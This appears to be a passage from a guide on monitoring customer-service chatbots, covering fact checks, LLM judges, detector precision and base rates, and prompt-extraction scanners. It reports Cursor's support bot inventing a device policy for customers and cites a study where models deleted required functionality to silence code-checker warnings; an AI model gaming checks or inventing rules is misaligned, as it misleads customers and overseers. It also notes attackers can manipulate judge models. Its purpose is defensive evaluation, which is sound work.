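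A fact table could handle this better by pairing the subject "bereavement" with the correct phrase "before you travel". The check would then flag any reply about these fares that left out the condition. This would cause some false alarms, but an airline probably gets few enough questions about bereavement fares for someone to read every flagged reply.

### Cursor's device limit

In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that switching between computers logged them out. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue*, published by Fortune, that customers who asked why received an email from "Sam", a bot, saying this was expected under a new login policy. No such policy existed. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a security feature.

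The story spread on programmers' forums, and some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, wrote that customers could use several machines and apologised for the bot's answer. eWeek reports that a security update had caused the logouts and that the company now labels replies written by AI.

chatbot-auditor's documentation gets this case wrong. It describes the invented rule as a cancellation policy and dates the incident to 2024. The cancellations were the customers' response to a false rule about devices.

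A fact-table entry with "device" as the subject and "multiple machines" as the correct phrase would have flagged the email. Without that entry, the fact check would probably have reported nothing, because the sentence about devices contains no price, opening time or policy period. Cursor might have had such an entry, since customers often ask how many computers a subscription covers. But companies generally write down only the rules they have, so a bot can still invent a rule about something nobody thought to mention.

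Cursor also had time to check the reply before sending it, because it was an email. A scanner could have held any message containing "policy" or "designed to" unless it matched an approved statement. Staff would have had to read many harmless messages, but customers who email a company generally expect to wait.

### Entailment models and judges

An entailment model is trained to classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It can compare a reply with a help page even when the two use different words. Given the shop's returns page, it should accept "two weeks" as well as "14 days", and reject "30 days". The correct label for the claim about copper pans would be "neither", because the returns page doesn't mention hobs.

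Some scanners already include an entailment model. garak, an open-source scanner for language models, uses one in a detector for tests where the tested model should contradict a misleading claim. The detector reports a failure if the entailment model finds no contradiction in the reply. By default, the detector truncates its input to 256 tokens, so it may raise a false alarm if a long reply corrects the claim only at the end.

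An LLM judge can make the same comparison and also consider the rest of the conversation. In the three-day refund example, it could tell from an earlier message whether the customer's goods were damaged. But such judges can be too strict, as Duenschede found.

Adding a language model brought no obvious benefit in the 2026 test of citation tools. RefChecker used a language model with web search to re-examine suspicious references, while CheckIfExist compared each reference with database records. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 problematic references and wrongly flagged 36 good ones. CheckIfExist found 31 and wrongly flagged 34. The tools also search different databases, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language model.

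A judge without a reference set has to rely on what it learned in training, which is less reliable than a lookup. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) describes a request for help with a software package that did not exist. Of the 17 models in the study, 16 treated the package as real. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied installation instructions, settings and a security tip. Even MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest hallucination rate in the study, attributed another nonexistent package to Microsoft. These models were answering questions, not judging replies, but a judge with the same gaps in its knowledge could easily approve an invented package. A search of the package registry would catch the mistake. If the package is real but its settings are invented, the search won't catch the error, and the scanner has to compare the reply with the package's documentation.

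A judge or an entailment model would have had a good chance of catching Air Canada's error, because the reply directly contradicted the page it linked to. The airline would not have needed to predict the mistake and write an entry for it. Cursor's case is harder because its documents may not have mentioned a device limit at all, and the correct verdict would then have been "neither".

A company can decide to treat a bot's statement about company policy as a failure when approved documents neither support nor contradict it. The scanner could then catch an invented rule that nobody had anticipated, but it would also flag true statements that the documents omit. Staff could add those missing facts to the help pages, which would reduce false alarms in the next scan and give the assistant more information to use.

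## How often are the alarms right, and what goes unseen?

A scanner's precision depends partly on how common the failure is, so a company can't calculate precision from recall and the false positive rate alone.

### Precision and the base rate

The base rate, *p*, is the share of all cases that are real failures. Let *r* be the scanner's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Among *N* cases there are *N* × *p* failures, and the scanner flags *N* × *p* × *r* of them. It also flags *N* × (1 − *p*) × *f* harmless cases. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, and *N* cancels out:

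`precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)`

In the first section, the kitchenware shop's rule had a recall of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 2 percent, and 5 percent of the conversations were failures. The formula gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.019), or 68 percent, which matches the count in the table.

Precision falls quickly as failures become rarer, and forgetting to allow for this is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) gives the example of a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because so many more healthy people take the test.

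When the events to be detected are rare, precision depends far more on the false positive rate than on recall. Axelsson imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. A detector that caught all 20 and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66 percent. If its recall dropped to 70 percent, its precision would fall only to 58 percent. If it instead flagged one harmless record in 1,000 while still catching all 20, its precision would fall to about 2 percent.

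### 100,000 messages with 100 attempts

Suppose that a chatbot receives 100,000 messages and 100 of them are attempts to extract its system prompt. The table applies the rates that Gakh and Bahsi measured for three scanners:

| Tool | Attempts found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 100 | 12,687 | 0.8% |
| Rebuff | 98 | 3,397 | 2.8% |
| Vigil, with a false positive rate of 0.3% | 84 | 300 | 22% |

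LLM Guard finds practically every attempt, but staff would have to read about 128 flagged messages for each one.

Vigil raised no false alarms in the test, but the table assumes a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent. A scanner with that rate would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of 1,000 harmless messages (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, nearly four-fifths of Vigil's alarms would be false. If only 10 of the 100,000 messages were attempts, fewer than 3 percent of its alarms would be correct.

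In this example, a scanner with high recall needs a false positive rate of about 0.1 percent for half of its alarms to be right. A company would have to run the scanner on about 3,000 harmless messages without a false alarm to show with reasonable confidence that it had reached that rate.

Axelsson shared Johnson's concern about lost credibility. He believed that if precision was low, a security officer would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even if there was time to investigate each one. He cited long-standing advice in security circles that the best time to get past an ordinary burglar alarm is during the day, when the guards are used to false alarms.

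### Estimating the failures that nobody flagged

Axelsson also calculated the probability that a case without an alarm is harmless. When failures are rare, this probability is close to 100 percent even for a useless scanner. If a scanner never raised an alarm in the example above, 99.9 percent of its unflagged messages would still be harmless. To measure recall, someone has to check the unflagged cases for failures.

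Reading a random sample is usually enough. Suppose that a rule flags 500 of 100,000 conversations, and staff confirm that 400 are real failures. They then draw 1,000 conversations at random from the 99,500 that the rule did not flag, and find five failures:

1. Five in 1,000 is 0.5 percent.
2. In 99,500 conversations, 0.5 percent is about 498 missed failures.
3. The rule found 400 of roughly 898 failures, so its recall is about 45 percent.

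The rule's precision is 80 percent, so staff who saw only its alarms would probably think that it was working well.

The estimate is rough because it depends on just five conversations. The 95 percent confidence interval for the number of missed failures runs from about 160 to 1,160, which puts recall between 26 and 71 percent. If staff read 4,000 conversations and found 20 failures, the range for recall would narrow to about 34 to 57 percent. If they read 1,000 and found none, there could still be about 300 failures among the unflagged conversations.

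The same sample also gives the company its base rate, here about 0.9 percent, which is better than relying on general figures. For example, chatbot-auditor states that when a dashboard shows 95 percent of conversations as resolved, the real share is usually 60 to 70 percent, but it cites no source.

Random sampling doesn't work for very rare failures. Rebuff would miss only about two of the 100 extraction attempts, and a sample of 1,000 unflagged messages would almost never include either. The company can instead mix known attempts into its test messages and count how many the scanner flags, though this measures recall only for the types of attempt it includes.

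The readers can miss failures too. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. Because checking a single conversation thoroughly could require extensive research, they had Claude Opus 4.6 label them. It classed 62,557 as failures of some kind. In 79 percent of these, the user gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. Another 12 percent were plainly visible, and the rest were mixed.

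A scanner that searches for complaints and angry words would miss most of those failures. The exact shares are less certain because a model assigned the labels. Also, 63 percent of the conversations had only one user message, so those users had little opportunity to complain. In longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50 percent. Customers of a shop may also complain more readily than people trying out a free chatbot.

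### Tests that share the rule's blind spots

Published recall figures are often too high because the same people wrote the rules and the test, as with chatbot-auditor's artificial conversations. If they didn't think of a phrase, it will be missing from both, so the test can't reveal the gap. The test also can't reveal false alarms set off by harmless messages they didn't anticipate.

Even detectors trained on thousands of examples can look much better than they are. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested detectors of malicious prompts on 18 collections of messages. It compared the usual method, which trains a detector on part of each collection and tests it on the rest, with training on all but one collection and testing on the one left out. The usual method gave scores 8.0 to 16.5 points higher on AUC, a measure of how reliably a detector ranks attacks above harmless messages. A simple classifier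 also identified a message's collection 96.6 percent of the time, so a detector can score well partly by learning the quirks of each collection.

Harmless messages from a new source can also cause many false alarms. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a prompt injection detector had an F1 above 0.98 on test messages from its own collection, but it misclassified about a third of the harmless messages on security topics from public sources. The original test did not reveal this problem. A shop's rate would probably be lower, because most of its customers don't write about computer security.

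In 1999, Axelsson had the same doubt about intrusion detection systems that seemed to raise very few false alarms, because their developers had trained them on data very similar to the test data. A company can avoid this by having someone other than the rule's author collect the test cases, preferably from real logs. It should also choose the scanner's threshold before the test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) does this for prompt injection detectors, keeping one threshold across several types of attack.

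### How rules age

A rule that worked last year can become less useful without anyone editing it, because the model, the business or the customers have changed.

Potts and Sudhof measured the effect of newer models by taking 2,000 single messages from the old conversations and having recent models answer them. Failures fell from 41.7 percent to under 10 percent. The signs of trouble also changed:

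| Sign of trouble | Old ChatGPT answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled conversation | 167 | 8 |
| Drift off the topic | 74 | 0 |
| Repetition | 7 | 0 |
| More than the user asked for | 344 | 558 |
| Malfunction | 30 | 69 |

Rules based on the old answers would have checked for stalled conversations and drift, which had nearly disappeared, and might have missed answers that went on too long. The study couldn't test loops over several messages, so it doesn't show whether a detector for repeated answers is out of date.

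A better model also lowers the precision of an unchanged rule, because it makes failures rarer. If a new model cut the shop's failures from 5 percent of conversations to 1 percent, the precision of the rule with 80 percent recall and a 2 percent false positive rate would fall from 68 to 29 percent. Staff might conclude that the rule had broken, although it would still flag 2 percent of harmless conversations, as before.

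A correct rule can also become wrong when the business changes, for example, if the shop extends its return period and nobody updates the reference set. Axelsson pointed out that a system with fixed patterns can't adapt to changes by itself.

A rule written for one language can miss every failure in another. If the shop begins to serve Spanish-speaking customers, an English phrase list will find no cases in their Spanish conversations where the chatbot refused to hand them to a person, so the report will undercount these failures. *EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) argues that safety tests for emotional-support chatbots hide failures when they use only one language and a fixed script. A scanner can at least detect the language of each conversation and list the conversations it can't check.

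To notice when rules go out of date, a company can record how often each one fires and investigate sudden changes. If a rule stops firing, the bot may have improved, or it may now make the same mistake in different words. Reading a new random sample of conversations after each change of model would show which.

### Limits in principle

Rules can't detect a kind of failure nobody has thought of, however well they are maintained. pytest-wardenbot's *Evaluation*, the documentation for a set of automated chatbot tests, acknowledges that no fixed collection catches all new attacks, and describes the tests as a quick check for known failures. The random samples and customers' complaints are the best sources of new failures. After staff write a rule for a new failure, they can run that rule on old logs to see how long the problem has existed.

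Some failures show no sign of trouble in the conversation log. Replies that answered a different question from the one the user meant, and confident false answers that the user accepted, were among the most common in the study by Potts and Sudhof. Comparing replies with a reference set helps with the false answers. For the others, the company has to look at what happened after the conversation. If the shop's returns desk refuses a kettle after 20 days and the customer shows them the chatbot's promise of 30, the desk has found an error. Repeated contacts about the same order are another useful sign.

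A scanner can't find events that the log doesn't record, so a report of "no failures" may only mean that the log lacked the data a check needed. Another log scanner, postflight, lists the detectors that are not working on the data supplied. In its sample output, two detectors are inactive because nobody has configured the settings they need. A scanner could give the same warning when a log has no transfer events, and the company could then start recording them or test the handover directly.

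People can also edit a system prompt until the scanner gives no more warnings, without improving the bot. The manager could satisfy a rule about handovers by adding a "Handover" heading with nothing under it. Nobody seems to have measured this directly for prompts, but *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measured something similar for computer code. The researchers gave language models the warnings from a program that checks code for security faults, and had the models rewrite the code.

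On one set of tasks, the share of working programs with no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but a separate security assessment confirmed a significant improvement in only two of them. Another set of tasks required programs to accept outside connections, which the checker flagged as unsafe. The models removed this ability in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave priority to the task. A prompt author who acts on every warning could likewise delete an instruction that the bot needs.

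On a third set, the checkers flagged at most 5.6 percent of the programs that worked but were insecure. A company should therefore judge a prompt edit by how the bot behaves afterwards. It can run the same test conversations before and after the change, without showing them to the person editing the prompt.

### Rules first, a judge second, a person last

A company can reduce false alarms by giving every flagged message to a model-based judge and having staff read only what the judge confirms. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper about automated searches for security holes, works through an example with a base rate of 5 percent. The first stage has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 30 percent. The second has 85 and 10 percent. Out of 1,000 cases:

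| | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| After second stage | 38 | 29 | 57% |

Precision improves fourfold, but overall recall falls from 90 percent to about 77 percent, because the second stage rejects some real failures.

With the same second stage, Rebuff's 3,495 alarms would shrink to about 420, of which 83 would be real. At a minute per message, staff could review them in seven hours instead of 58. The judge would make the work manageable, but four out of five alarms would still be false because of the low base rate.

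This arithmetic assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently. *Agentic Security* warns that they often don't, especially when both use the same model with different instructions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two cheap classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, as the first stage and three inexpensive language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, as the second. All five judged 5,003 items, such as whether an essay or a chatbot's reply met a given criterion, and the researchers compared their verdicts with people's.

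The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers, but each classifier was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. When Jev was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. More expensive language models repeated the same mistakes. Combining a classifier with a language model therefore improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the right answers to choose the thresholds.

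A fixed rule may complement a judge better than another trained model would, because it fails in different ways. A phrase list flags "I'm a manager at a restaurant" because of the word "manager", a mistake a language model should easily avoid, since the customer isn't asking for a person. *Agentic Security* likewise recommends a second stage that differs from the first in some important way, such as a rule-based check. But Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test fixed rules, so it is uncertain how independent a rule's errors would be from a judge's on real customer conversations.

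A judge that checks only what the rule flagged could not raise recall above 45 percent in the sampling example. The company could instead have the judge read everything. At the prices Rao and Callison-Burch paid, 100,000 judgements would cost between about 37 dollars with GPT-5.6 Luna and 410 dollars with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Checking each conversation for seven kinds of failure would cost up to seven times as much, and long conversations would cost more. Many companies could still afford this, though probably not for every message at a very large service.

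A judge model that reads every message can also raise mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. Gakh and Bahsi measured a false positive rate of 2.1 percent with GPT-4o as the judge in Rebuff, which would mean about 2,100 false alarms in 100,000 messages and a precision of 4 percent. With the older GPT-3.5-turbo, the false positive rate was 49.9 percent. Gakh and Bahsi also showed that an attacker can manipulate the judge directly.

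Agreement between automated judges is weak evidence that they are right. Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 read full conversations. The two models agreed 86 percent of the time on whether and how a conversation had failed. Agreement rose to 94 percent when they saw only a short list of signs that models had tagged beforehand, such as "user expresses frustration". But both were reading the same list, so any mistakes in it would affect both. Rao and Callison-Burch found that on criteria with graded scores, the automated judges agreed with one another more than with people. A company therefore needs some human labels to check its judge, just as it does for its rules.

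In another type of two-stage system, the first stage settles the clear cases and passes on only the uncertain ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, reports that one such system cut the cost of judging by 70 to 80 percent and lost less than 2 percent in accuracy. According to the survey, a first stage that does little better than guessing will pass on 90 to 100 percent of the cases and save almost nothing. A simple keyword rule doesn't suit this design, because a conversation without the keyword isn't necessarily a clear case.

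A system can save money overall even if one of its stages is useless. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives an example of three stages costing 1, 2 and 100 per case. The first settles no cases and the second settles 99 percent, so the average cost is 1 + 2 + 0.01 × 100, or 4. This is 25 times cheaper than sending every case to the last stage, but removing the first stage would lower the cost to 3. The paper recommends continuing to measure how many cases each stage settles, because a system that saved money at launch can later start to lose it.

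For most companies, it is probably best to run the rules on every conversation and have the judge read all the flagged ones, plus as many of the others as the budget allows. Staff should read the alarms that the judge confirms, along with a small random sample of the alarms it rejects and of the conversations that neither stage flagged. Without those samples, nobody would notice if the judge started rejecting real failures.

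An alarm about possible danger to a customer should go straight to a person, even if most such alarms are false. For less urgent problems, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all. For example, a company could have staff review possible extraction attempts only when the same user has set off several alarms within a day. This would save staff a lot of reading, but they would miss anyone who extracts the system prompt with one message.
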